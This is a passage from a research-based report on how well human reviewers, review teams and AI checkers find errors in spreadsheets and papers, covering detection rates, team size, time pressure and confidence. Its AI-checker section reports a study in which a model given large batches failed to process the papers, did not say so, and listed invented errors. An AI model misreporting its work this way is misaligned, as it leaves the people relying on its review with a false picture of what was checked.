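of all the errors. If they notice one omission in five, the rate rises to 48%. Both figures are illustrations, because reliable measurements of how often reviewers notice a missing line are lacking. They do suggest caution in applying an average from seeded errors to a workbook that may be incomplete.

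The wall task included one direct test of how well people find natural errors, though only in their own work. After 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors, students got their spreadsheets back without knowing whether they contained any. Of the 19 students with a wrong model, three (16%) found and corrected the error. None of the students with a correct model changed anything.

Panko had expected a low rate, since the thinking that led someone to make an error may also prevent them from seeing it later. The students' models were also less clearly laid out than an experimenter's spreadsheet. Omissions, which made up more than half of the errors in the task, may also have lowered the rate. No other students checked the same 19 models, so the study can't separate these explanations. The 16% is a reason to have someone other than the author review a model, but it is not an estimate of what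 an independent reviewer would find.

At software companies, inspections usually begin with a meeting in which the author explains what the program has to do and how it works. Panko considers this critical for finding omissions, because reviewers can then compare the work with its purpose. A list of everything the shop pays for would be enough to expose the missing interest. The list has to come from somewhere other than the spreadsheet, or it may leave out the interest too.

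### Large errors in the results

Panko found no evidence that a quick look at the results catches at least the most serious errors, though many people expect it to. He cites two studies that suggest the contrary, one by Klein, Goodhue and Davis and one by Ricketts.

Ricketts (1990), in *Powers-of-Ten Information Biases*, studied figures that were consistently too high or too low by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. People rarely noticed these errors, and they did not do significantly better when the figures were further off or when told specifically to look for such errors. Those who did notice used more effective ways of searching for wrong information and verifying it.

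Ricketts attributes the difficulty to the fact that the figures agreed with one another and people had little opportunity to check them against an outside source. For example, if someone enters every amount in the shop's statement with an extra zero, revenue becomes $6,000,000 and net income $440,000. Net income is still 7.3% of revenue, tax is still 20% of profit, and sales have grown by the same percentage as before. Since every comparison within the statement looks normal, a reviewer has to know roughly how much the shop sells to notice the error.

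Ricketts's finding doesn't cover a single figure with an extra zero, which should be easier to notice because it no longer fits with the rest. But most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals failed to correct the expense limit that was too low by a factor of ten.

An error can also be large enough to matter without making the result look strange, as with the $998 bid for the wall. Comparing the total with last year's will catch some errors if last year's total is right. But if the author reuses the same spreadsheet every year, a planning error will affect both totals and the comparison will look reassuring.

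### Teaching reviewers the kinds of error

Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, used two online exercises to test whether telling reviewers what kinds of error exist helps them overlook fewer. Each exercise had a simple spreadsheet about building a wall, a written description of the task and seven seeded errors, one of each type. Participants had to point out each wrong cell and name the type of error, and they did not know how many errors there were.

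Twelve professionals did the first exercise without help and found 48% of the errors. Seven did the second with a classification of error types in front of them and found 41%. The findings differed between *quantitative errors*, which make a result wrong immediately, and *qualitative errors*, which are weaknesses that may cause a wrong result later. An example of a qualitative error is a tax rate typed into a formula, where someone may forget to update it.

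| | Without the classification | With the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative errors found | 63% | 43% |
| Qualitative errors found | 28% | 38% |
| All errors found | 48% | 41% |

In their abstract, Purser and Chadwick write that knowing the error types significantly improves people's ability to find qualitative errors. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the results give no firm answer on whether this knowledge helps overall. The caution is justified. The seven people who knew the types each had three qualitative errors to find, and together they found eight out of a possible 21. At the first group's rate they would have found about six, so the improvement is about two errors. They also found five or six fewer quantitative errors than they would have at the first group's rate.

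The groups were also very small, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The seven professionals had all asked for feedback on the first exercise. That feedback explained the errors in the first spreadsheet and the classification, so they had some practice and were probably more interested than the others, but they still found fewer errors. Perhaps the second spreadsheet was harder, or naming the errors distracted them from finding them. Purser and Chadwick also discarded the answers of anyone who reported no errors, which makes the detection rates look better than they were.

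One participant said that some errors were easy to find, but that matching the spreadsheet to the written description made the others harder. Reviewers have to do this matching to find planning errors and omissions, even if they have a list of error types. Knowing the names of error types may therefore not be what reviewers lack.

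## What a second or third reviewer adds

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students working alone found an average of 63% of the eight errors in a spreadsheet. When they inspected it again in 20 groups of three, the groups found an average of 83%.

The whole gain came from combining the errors that each group's three members had already found. No group found a new error while working together, and one group failed to report an error that a member had found earlier. Combining the members' lists without a meeting would have worked at least as well, and Panko questions whether the group stage is necessary.

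Working in groups helped most with the errors that single students found hardest, partly because easy errors leave little room for improvement. When 90% of reviewers find an error, two more reviewers can raise the rate by at most ten points. When only 36% find it, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.64³, or 74%, a gain of 38 points. The gain is small again for extremely hard errors. Only 2% of Anderson's reviewers found the Year 2000 date problem, so three such reviewers would find it about 6% of the time.

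### Why three reviewers miss the same errors

If each student independently had a 63% chance of finding each error, all three members of a group would miss a given error with probability 0.37³, or 5%, so groups would find 95% of the errors. Pairs would find 86%, which is more than Panko's groups of three reported.

Real groups do worse because some errors are harder than others, so an error that one person misses is likely to be one that the next person misses too. If *p* is the chance that one reviewer finds a particular error, then *k* reviewers who work separately find that error with probability

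1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the team's expected detection rate is the average of this over all the errors. Suppose that reviewers find half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 36% of the time. A single reviewer still finds 63% on average. Three reviewers find nearly all of the easy half but only 74% of the hard half, or 87% overall.

The table compares this case with three others in which one reviewer also finds 63%:

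| Reviewers | All errors at 63% | Half at 90%, half at 36% | Half at 95%, half at 31% | 85% of errors at 74%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

The last two columns both come close to Panko's 83%, but they differ on how much a fourth reviewer would add. The gain is five points if reviewers can sometimes find the hard errors, and about one point if nobody can. Results for groups of three can't show which is closer to the truth. In all of the last three columns, where errors differ in difficulty, the second reviewer adds at least 13 points and the third adds at most eight.

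We can do the same calculation with measured rates from Anderson's experiment, because we know what share of the 65 reviewers found each of the 15 errors. Three of those reviewers, working separately, would find 66% of the errors between them on average. Ten would find 85%, missing about two of the 15. If all 15 errors had been equally hard to find, ten reviewers would have found 99%.

### Fagan's procedure

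Software companies have long had teams inspect programs. Most follow a procedure that Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, which Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, recommends for spreadsheets. It has four phases:

1. The author introduces the program to the team at a first meeting.
2. Each member inspects the program alone, often for up to two hours, because people find fewer errors when they hurry.
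3. At a second meeting, the team goes over the errors that members found, and perhaps looks for more. It decides which ones are real and how serious they are, but does not repair them.
4. The team reports the results, so that the organisation can learn how many errors its people make and find.

A moderator manages the process. The team inspects one small part of the program at a time because people find fewer errors when the part is too long.

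Panko contrasts this with a widely cited 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers guide to controlling spreadsheets in financial reporting. The guide puts inspection tenth in a list of twelve controls and recommends that one person do it. Panko objects that a single inspector won't find a high percentage of the errors, though even his groups of three missed 17%.

### How large a team should be

In a 1997 experiment on program inspection by Johnson and Tjahjono, which Panko cites, individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three found 44% on average. The best team found 63%, the same share that Panko's students found working alone on their small spreadsheet. If all the errors had been equally hard to find, the average team would have found 54%, so these reviewers also tended to miss the same errors.

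The most realistic test of team size took place at the telephone equipment company Lucent. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months while developers there built a compiler. For each inspection they drew one, two or four reviewers at random, mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The defects were natural, so nobody knew how many there were, and the researchers instead compared how many each team found per thousand lines of code.

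Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. This is puzzling because developers in teams of four each found as many defects as developers in pairs, and members of the same team typically had no defects in common on their lists. Teams of four should therefore have brought about twice as many different defects to the meeting. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams dismissed some real defects, since they dropped a larger share of the items that members reported.

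The study may also have had too little data to show a benefit. The typical inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, and an average piece of code had about 300 lines, so each inspection found only three or four defects. With so few, two lists can easily have none in common. The comparison also included only 26 inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four. The researchers had calculated in advance that five inspections per condition would be enough to detect a moderate difference in detection rates, but the calculation depended on how evenly defects were spread across the code.

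Other evidence on larger teams conflicts. Porter and colleagues mention uncontrolled data in which teams of three, four and five did equally well, while Panko cites a study of industrial inspections in which adding a fourth member made a notable difference. The evidence for adding a second reviewer is much stronger than for adding a fourth.

Lucent also tried having two teams inspect the same code. Two pairs did no better than one team of four, and two single reviewers did no better than one pair. In some of these inspections, the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. With pairs, this raised the typical time from request to meeting from about 10 working days to 20, so the researchers stopped doing it after four inspections. They found no reliable improvement in detection to justify the delay.

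### What the meeting contributes

Panko's groups found no new errors in their meetings, but some software teams have. At Lucent, 30% of the defects that teams recorded first came up in the meeting. Porter and colleagues cite one earlier figure of about 25% and another of about 5% from 50 inspections of software designs.

How thoroughly people read beforehand probably explains some of this variation. Porter and colleagues suggest that reviewers of designs may prepare more carefully, because a mistake in a design can do more damage. Panko's students had to keep reading for the full 45 minutes. A reviewer who has barely read the work before the meeting can still find new errors there, but would probably have found many of them by reading properly.

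Meetings can also lose errors. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta had 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers work in teams of three to inspect requirements, the documents that describe what a program must do. In both groups, the meetings turned up new faults, but members also failed to report faults they had found alone, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

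A stronger reason to meet is to sort out false alarms. Only 13% of the items that Lucent's developers noted while reading were real defects. Many of the rest concerned style, and about half needed no change. The meetings removed about a quarter of all items before the author had to deal with them.

Sorting reports by how many team members made them is risky. Suppose half the errors are easy, with each reviewer having a 90% chance of finding each one, and half are hard, with a 36% chance. If a team of three keeps only the errors that at least two members found, it keeps 97% of the easy errors but only 30% of the hard ones. Overall, it keeps 63% of the errors, no more than one reviewer finds alone. Often only one person notices a hard error, so the team should check every report against the formula, however many members made it.

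### Giving reviewers different tasks

If reviewers miss the same errors because they all search the same way, giving them different tasks should help. Porter and Votta tested this with two specifications. The first, for a system that monitors water levels, had 24 pages and 42 known natural faults, and the second, for a car's cruise control, had 31 pages and 26 known natural faults.

Some teams searched however they liked, guided by a list of fault types. Others used a detailed checklist based on questions from industry. In both cases, all members of a team had the same task. A third set of teams used what Porter and Votta call scenarios, in which each member followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types.

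Teams with scenarios found more faults than the others, among both students and professionals. The checklist made no difference, and neither did Purser and Chadwick's classification of spreadsheet errors, which also listed what can go wrong but not how to look for it.

Teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, because if they had switched methods, they might still have applied the scenarios. Porter and Votta therefore can't rule out that some of these teams were simply better. Scenarios also give each reviewer both a narrower task and a more definite procedure, and the experiment doesn't show which helped.

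For the shop's income statement, one reviewer could compare each formula with its neighbours, a second could check the pricing and tax rules, and a third could look only for missing costs. But if one reviewer works carelessly, nobody else covers that part. Porter and colleagues think this may be why companies rarely divide the work this way.

### Estimating how many errors remain

The overlap between two reviewers' lists can help estimate how many errors both have missed. Biologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If few are, the lake probably holds many fish.

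Suppose Ana finds 12 errors in a workbook, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's errors. If he also found half of all the errors, there are 20 in total:

errors in total ≈ Ana's errors × Ben's errors / errors on both lists = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. This is Mills's method for estimating the number of errors in a program, except that the errors Ana found take the place of planted ones.

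The estimate is sensitive to small changes. With 7 errors in common instead of 6, the total would be about 17 and 2 errors would remain. With 5 in common, the total would be 24 and 7 would remain.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes Ben is as likely to find an error that Ana missed as one that she found. When some errors are hard for everyone, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, a workbook might have 100 errors, of which each reviewer finds half 90% of the time and the other half 36% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 63 errors, and 47 errors are on both lists. The formula gives 63 × 63 / 47, or about 84 errors in total. The two reviewers have found 79 different errors, so they would expect about 5 to remain, but 21 do.

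Errors that no reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If Ana and Ben both find the same 12 errors, the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining errors, even if the workbook leaves out a whole category of costs.

The opposite can happen when reviewers look for different things. If an accountant finds 10 errors in the accounting, a spreadsheet specialist finds 10 errors in the formulas, and only one error is on both lists, the formula gives an estimate of 100 errors. With no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and gave it up, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects.

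When two people have the same review task, the estimate of remaining errors is best treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of several errors is a good reason to continue the review. Errors may remain even when the estimate is zero, so a zero is a poor reason to stop.

### AI systems as additional reviewers

An AI checker is a cheap way to get a second or third reading. Most current checkers use large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. A checker's value to a team depends mainly on whether it finds errors that the human reviewers miss.

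Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit and loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 seeded errors. The models found between 2 and 12 of the errors, and 8 (67%) on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12. The stronger models usually noticed wrong references in formulas, but many models missed misspelled headings and a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. The models were also inconsistent in noticing profit formulas that left out fixed costs.

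A harder test had four errors in formulas that used named cells to classify triangles by the lengths of their sides. Models could earn one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it. The best score was 3 out of 8, and several models scored zero. No model detected or fixed the errors in the two formulas that returned the wrong side.

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found execution errors more often than planning errors, while Thorne's stronger models were better at finding faulty logic than wrong numbers typed into cells. If that difference is real, people and models would complement each other. But the two studies used different spreadsheets, and no published experiment seems to have had people and current models inspect the same one.

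Tests on scientific papers show more about how much reviewers' findings overlap, though only for AI systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. Litvak then gave the papers to 11 systems, including several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The general-purpose models together found 91, and all the systems together found 93.

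Pooling different systems helped a great deal, but running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second review by the same model probably adds little.

The systems still tended to miss the same errors. The best GPT model found 71 errors, the best Claude model 60, the best Gemini model 42, and Refine.ink, one of the commercial tools, 57. If these four had missed errors independently, only about 3 errors would have escaped them all. In fact, all 11 systems missed the same 7 errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about planning the study in advance and reporting every measure. A careful reader might have asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems did.

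Litvak's numbers are approximate because he used a language model to judge whether each comment matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its judgments. He also made the errors harder to find after the models found the first set too easily, so the detection rates partly reflect how hard he made the test.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical. For the astrophysics papers, they calculated the correlations between the errors found by six systems or groups of systems. A correlation of 0 means that two systems find the same errors only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they find exactly the same errors. The values ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two reviewers working independently would have a correlation of 0.31 if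 each had a 90% chance of finding any given error in one half of the set and a 36% chance in the other half.

Skepthical found 71% of the astrophysics errors. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that Zubeldia and colleagues gave detailed instructions, found 61%. The correlation between their misses was 0.27, so together they would find about 83%, compared with 89% if they missed errors independently. The correlation was close to zero for errors in citations and in numbers, which the two systems checked differently. Skepthical had to retrieve and read the cited papers, which Claude Code never did, while Claude Code wrote its own programs to check the numbers. As with Porter and Votta's scenarios, reviewers seem to be more useful to each other when they use different methods.

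AI checkers also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, because the papers had flaws of their own, but a person would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find out. All 11 systems together made more than 3,600 comments, including duplicates.

Where researchers have measured false alarms, the rates are moderate. Zubeldia and colleagues estimated false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors, although AI models did most of the judging and many of the comments about mathematics were wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used human judges in *To Err Is Human*. Their GPT-5 checker, which reviews its own findings before reporting them, flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and the researchers confirmed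 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted in their own papers.

A checker can fail badly when it gets too much material at once. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors such as absurd phrases and reversed statements in academic papers, and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 180 of them in 60 papers. It found 50% when given one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference that could be due to chance. In large batches it found 2.8%. Its report did not mention that it had failed to process the papers, and listed invented errors that resembled the planted ones. Someone who reads only that report could easily mistake this for a thorough review.

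Suppose that a person finds 60% of the errors in a workbook and an AI checker finds 70%. If they miss errors independently, together they find 88%. With a correlation of 0.3, they find 81%. Both figures assume that the person follows up every correct report, and both are too high if the workbook has many omissions. If 31% of the errors are omissions and neither reviewer finds any of these, then even with independent misses on everything else they find only

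0.69 × 88% = 61%

of all the errors, compared with 41% for the person alone. This is a pessimistic case, since AI systems do notice some omissions. But nearly four fifths of the errors still in the workbook would then be things that its author left out, and another reader who sees only the workbook would be unlikely to find them.

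## Time spent and time pressure

In Panko's 1999 experiment, students who had to search for the full 45 minutes found 63% of the errors. A second group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52%. Panko left this group out of the 1999 paper and described it only in 2006, in a few sentences.

The first group found about 5.0 of the spreadsheet's eight errors per person, and the second found about 4.2. Reviewers who choose when to stop apparently stop while there are still errors they could find. Panko presents the result as evidence that rushing error detection is disastrous, although no one rushed these students. He doesn't state how many students took part or whether he assigned them to the two groups at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the students.

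Comparing fast and slow reviewers in other experiments doesn't show whether spending more time helps, because ability affects both speed and results. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, professionals took less time than students and corrected more errors.

### A formula for checking time

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, has a simple formula for what extra time is worth. Koopman published it in 1946, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses it to calculate how much checking of an AI draft is worth its cost. The chance that a reviewer finds an error within *V* minutes, if the error is there, is

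s(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error, not the number of reviewers, and exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The formula assumes that a reviewer has the same chance each minute of finding an error they have not yet found. The share of errors still hidden then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, so the reviewer finds fewer errors in each minute than in the one before.

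The 45-minute group gives a value for *k*. If 1 − exp(−45/*k*) is 63%, then *k* is about 45 minutes. For 32 minutes the formula predicts

1 − exp(−32/45) = 51%

which is one point below the 52% that Panko measured.

The agreement is encouraging, but two points cannot confirm a curve. Suppose instead that reviewers can never find 15% of the errors and that the formula applies only to the rest, with a *k* of 33 minutes. This version fits both groups at least as well:

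| Minutes of checking | Found if every error can be found | Found if 15% cannot be found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51% | 52% |
| 45 | 63% | 63% |
| 60 | 73% | 71% |
| 90 | 86% | 79% |
| 180 | 98% | 85% |

In both versions, extending a review from 45 to 60 minutes raises the predicted detection rate by eight to ten points. For long reviews, the first version predicts almost complete detection, while the rate levels off in the second.

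Panko's groups of three found 83% of the errors, which is a reason to doubt the first version of the formula. The formula treats three people who search separately for 45 minutes like one person who searches for 135 minutes, so the first version predicts 95% for the groups and the second predicts 84%. Using a single *k* for easy and hard errors therefore overestimates the share of errors that long reviews find.

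The formula also assumes that people search as well in the third hour as in the first, and that they search without a system. Someone who reads a spreadsheet once from top to bottom finds errors roughly in proportion to how far they have read, then finds no more unless they start again. Lijo tried other curves for how detection rises with time, and several of the paper's exact results no longer held. The formula is useful for rough estimates near review times already measured, but it can't show what a reviewer would find in a whole day.

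### Pace and length of session

Software companies have much more experience with inspection, and many limit both its speed and its length. In 2016 Panko put the limits at about 100 lines of code an hour and about one hour per session, and said that detection falls when either is exceeded. Fagan's procedure is less strict. It commonly limits sessions to two hours, and Aurigemma and Panko trace a pace of 100 to 200 lines an hour to him.

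Panko's evidence on the effect of speed comes from published records of code inspections in industry, including those by Russell and by Weller. Nobody knows how many errors the inspected code contained, and reviewers may read simple code quickly because there is little in it to find, so a fast inspection that reports few errors isn't necessarily a bad one.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, by developers who used the Personal Software Process, in which programmers keep detailed records of their own work. Review pace affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after the researchers allowed for developers' ability and other differences. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those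 in their designs. This is good evidence that pace matters, though the developers were checking their own work and chose their own speed.

The evidence from NASA is mixed. In the early 1990s the agency used its inspection records to set a recommended range of pages per hour and a limit of two hours for inspection meetings. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested both with data from 2,529 inspections, although many records lacked the figures for one test or the other. The table gives the average number of defects found, with the number of inspections in brackets:

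| Guideline and period | Inspections that followed it | Inspections that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour, up to 1994 | 15.6 (115) | 7.4 (355) |
| Pages per hour, from 1995 | 4.4 (23) | 4.1 (134) |
| Meeting under two hours, up to 1994 | 8.5 (460) | 22.7 (29) |
| Meeting under two hours, from 1995 | 3.7 (184) | 27.6 (7) |

In the older data, teams that kept to the recommended pace found about twice as many defects. In the newer data they did no better, but only 23 inspections had followed the guideline. Over both periods, teams at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour. The formula predicts this pattern, since reviewers find fewer defects in the later minutes on a page than in the first ones.

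Teams found far more defects in meetings that ran over the two-hour limit than in shorter ones. This may be because teams with many defects to discuss need longer meetings, so it isn't clear evidence against the limit. Some of the long meetings may also have been several short ones that a project recorded as a single total. Shull and Seaman suspected this and removed all durations over four hours, but the difference remained. Their data can't show whether people who read alone for more than two hours miss more defects.

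Limits on the amount of code in one review have similar support. An article on CM Crossroads recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time because the number of defects found per line dropped sharply above 200. It draws on a book from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The drop may also have occurred because larger pieces of code have fewer defects per line.

Nobody seems to have established such limits for spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko found no formal studies of how many formulas people should inspect at once, and in 2016 Panko still listed limits on size and speed as a topic for future research. The software figures don't apply directly to spreadsheets, since one formula can do the work of several lines of code. A pace of 100 lines an hour allows 36 seconds per line, whereas Panko's students had more than two minutes for each distinct formula and still missed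 37% of the errors.

A limit on inspection speed would also have to depend on the length of the formulas. *Sarbanes-Oxley* reports that Panko's students found fewer of the errors in longer formulas, and suggests that inspectors should slow down when they reach one. Until better evidence exists, the students' pace of about 27 distinct formulas an hour is a reasonable upper limit, or 27 to 53 in a session of one to two hours.

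### Hours spent on real workbooks

Reviews of working spreadsheets take from a few hours to several weeks. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) report in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* that auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of the 50 operational spreadsheets. The shortest audit took 0.8 hours and the longest 15.3, including time spent recording and classifying errors. In an earlier study by Cragg and King of 20 spreadsheets from ten companies, reviews averaged two hours.

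Commercial reviewers take much longer. Aurigemma and Panko cite 25 to 75 hours for moderately sized spreadsheets at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam, and 25 to several hundred hours for firms in the City of London. From their own experience of commercial inspections, they give an average of about 50 hours per person in teams of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total. The US Army Corps of Engineers spends a few hundred hours reviewing each new planning model. It introduced these reviews after opponents in legal disputes inspected its models and found errors.

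Powell and colleagues consider 3.25 hours a reasonable time to spend on a spreadsheet that is important to an organisation. They wanted a method that used the auditors' time efficiently and did not claim it would find every error. To save time, the auditors started with a program that mapped which formulas in each worksheet were copies of others, so cells that broke the pattern stood out. They then checked cells that the software had flagged as risky, and finally read the formulas they had not yet reviewed. They found 44% of the 483 mistakes from the maps, 37% from the flags and 18% from reading the remaining formulas.

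Aurigemma and Panko doubt that the auditors had enough time for the last step, reading the spreadsheets. They cite the pace of software inspection and note that the auditors could not talk to the people who had built the spreadsheets. A hurried auditor who hasn't been told what a model is for will probably miss many planning errors, which a map of copied formulas doesn't reveal. Reading may therefore have found only a small share of the errors because the auditors could read so little. Powell and colleagues had already attributed much of that small share to their order of work, since software had found many of the errors that reading would have caught.

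The criticism applies more to large workbooks than to typical ones. The median workbook in the sample had 105 distinct formulas according to one program and 193 according to the other, because the two programs identify copied formulas differently. At that size, 3.25 hours allows one to two minutes per distinct formula, not far below the pace of Panko's students, although some of the time went on paperwork. The highest counts were 1,685 distinct formulas with the first program and 4,081 with the second. No audit took longer than 15.3 hours, so the auditors of those workbooks spent at most 33 seconds per distinct formula by the lower count and 13 by the higher.

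Powell and colleagues write that an effective audit takes five to ten hours, or less if the auditor knows the subject or can ask the developer. The audits in their study averaged less than five hours.

In 2016 Panko added a second argument, which compared the short audits with more intensive inspections that averaged about a week of one person's work. The short audits found wrong results in about 0.9% of formula cells, while the intensive inspections had found errors in 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% of cells. One would expect a difference in this direction if the short audits missed many errors. If the auditors found 40% of the wrong results, for instance, the true rate would be about 2.2%. But the three higher rates come from only three spreadsheets, which may have contained more errors.

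Neither side can show what share of the errors its reviews find. The long commercial reviews may find far more errors than the short audits, or only slightly more. A fair test would be to give some teams 3 hours and others 50 hours to review the same workbooks, which would contain known errors.

Panko bases his estimate of the time needed on data from software companies. In a sample of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources. Companies that test this thoroughly start with errors in 2% to 5% of lines and reduce that to about 0.1% to 0.3% over several rounds of inspection and other tests. For spreadsheets, Panko expects testing to need 20% to 40% of total development time. A workbook that took 40 hours to build would therefore need 10 to 27 hours of checking, which is more than Powell's auditors usually spent and about as much as the shortest commercial reviews.

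### Reviewers with a deadline

Panko's second group stopped because they thought they had finished, but a reviewer with a deadline may know that work remains and have to decide what to leave out. A minimum review time may help people who stop too early, although they may not keep looking for errors while they wait for it to end. Reviewers who have too little time need more of it or less to check.

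Most of the experiments that impose deadlines on people checking financial information come from auditing. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, varied how much time auditors had for a task. According to later researchers' summaries, auditors with less time did more per minute but did a worse job.

The work that auditors leave out under time pressure depends on their instructions. *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by McDaniel in which auditors with a detailed work programme dropped some steps entirely and completed the others. Auditors with looser instructions tended to do part of every step and finish none. The first kind of gap is easier for a later reader to see. A reviewer who has checked four of six worksheets can report exactly that, but one who has skimmed all six may believe,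 and report, that they fully reviewed the workbook.

Experiments by Choo and by Glover suggest that auditors' judgement improves when pressure rises from low to moderate. Panko cites a similar pattern in work by Swain and Guttman on how often people make errors. They estimate that very little stress doubles the normal error rate. Moderately high stress also doubles it for experienced people following a fixed procedure, but multiplies it by five for experienced people whose task requires diagnosis and decisions. Reviewing involves plenty of diagnosis, but these figures are only suggestive for reviewers because they concern people carrying out tasks rather than looking for other people's errors.

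Mocadlo tested more directly which parts of a check suffer under time pressure. Experienced auditors received two tasks and one time limit for both, which was either longer or shorter than the estimated time needed. The objective task was to verify that sales transactions had been recorded correctly. The subjective task was to assess an accounting estimate by forming their own expectation of what it should be. Auditors could do the tasks in either order, and most began with the objective one.

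Mocadlo let auditors choose whether to start with an objective task or a subjective one, which was an estimate. Among those who started with the objective task, a shorter time limit lowered performance on the subjective task but did not affect performance on the objective one. Among those who started with the subjective task, performance fell about equally on both. Mocadlo had expected that telling auditors the estimate carried a high risk of error would make them start with it and improve their work on it, but it did neither. The two patterns may partly reflect differences between the auditors who chose each order.

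Mocadlo attributes the result to how easily others can judge whether an auditor has done the work. A recorded sale either matches its invoice or doesn't, so an auditor gains little by checking it half-heartedly. But an auditor who bases the expected value of an estimate only on last year's figure has formally completed the task while ignoring everything that has changed since.

Reviewing a spreadsheet involves both objective tasks, such as checking that a sum covers the right rows, and subjective ones, such as asking whether the model uses a sensible growth rate or leaves out a cost. If reviewers respond to deadlines as most of Mocadlo's auditors did, they will keep checking references and cut back on the questions that reveal planning errors and omissions, which people already find harder to detect. No experiment has confirmed this for spreadsheets, but earlier studies that Mocadlo reviews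 found a similar pattern. Braun found that time pressure reduced auditors' performance on a secondary, subjective part of a task but did not change it on the main, objective part. Bowrin and King found that a shorter time limit lowered performance on a complex task but made no difference on a simple one.

Evidence from real audits also indicates that outside deadlines matter. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave certain companies less time to file their annual reports. Research that Mocadlo cites found that these companies later became more likely to have to correct their published accounts, especially those whose financial year ended in December, when auditors are busiest. Other research found lower audit quality at companies that file close to their deadline, but this is weaker evidence because companies with disordered accounts are likely to be both late and hard to audit.

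Advance warning of time pressure seems to help. In an experiment by Low and Tan, which Mocadlo also cites, auditors who knew beforehand that time would be short tended to perform better, particularly when they were told to work out alternative procedures. A reviewer who learns on Monday that they will have two hours on Friday can arrange to talk to the workbook's author and decide which formulas to read first.

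## Reviewers' confidence and what they expect to find

Reviewers who can choose when to stop do so when they think they have found enough errors. What they find therefore depends partly on whether they believe that the work is correct, that the review has caught its errors, or that errors are rare to begin with.

How sure a reviewer should be that the work is correct depends on the other two. Suppose a workbook has *n* distinct formulas, each with the same chance *e* of being wrong, and the reviewer notices a wrong formula with probability *d*. A formula that the reviewer passes is either correct, with probability 1 − *e*, or wrong and missed, with probability *e*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *ed*. If the reviewer passes every formula, the chance that at least one is wrong is

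1 − ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *ed*))^*n*

For 100 distinct formulas and a review that finds nothing, this gives:

| Chance that a formula is wrong | Detection rate | Chance that at least one error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 56% |
| 2% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 4% |

With the realistic figures in the top row, the review lowers the chance of an error from 87% to 56%. A reviewer who wrongly believes they catch 95% of errors, or that only one formula in 1,000 is wrong, would feel safe after the same review.

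### Authors' confidence in their own spreadsheets

Most research on confidence is about people who have just built a spreadsheet rather than reviewers. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced users built three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident". In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) points out that this was only a four on a five-point scale, which may mean moderate confidence. He therefore asked people to state their confidence as a probability.

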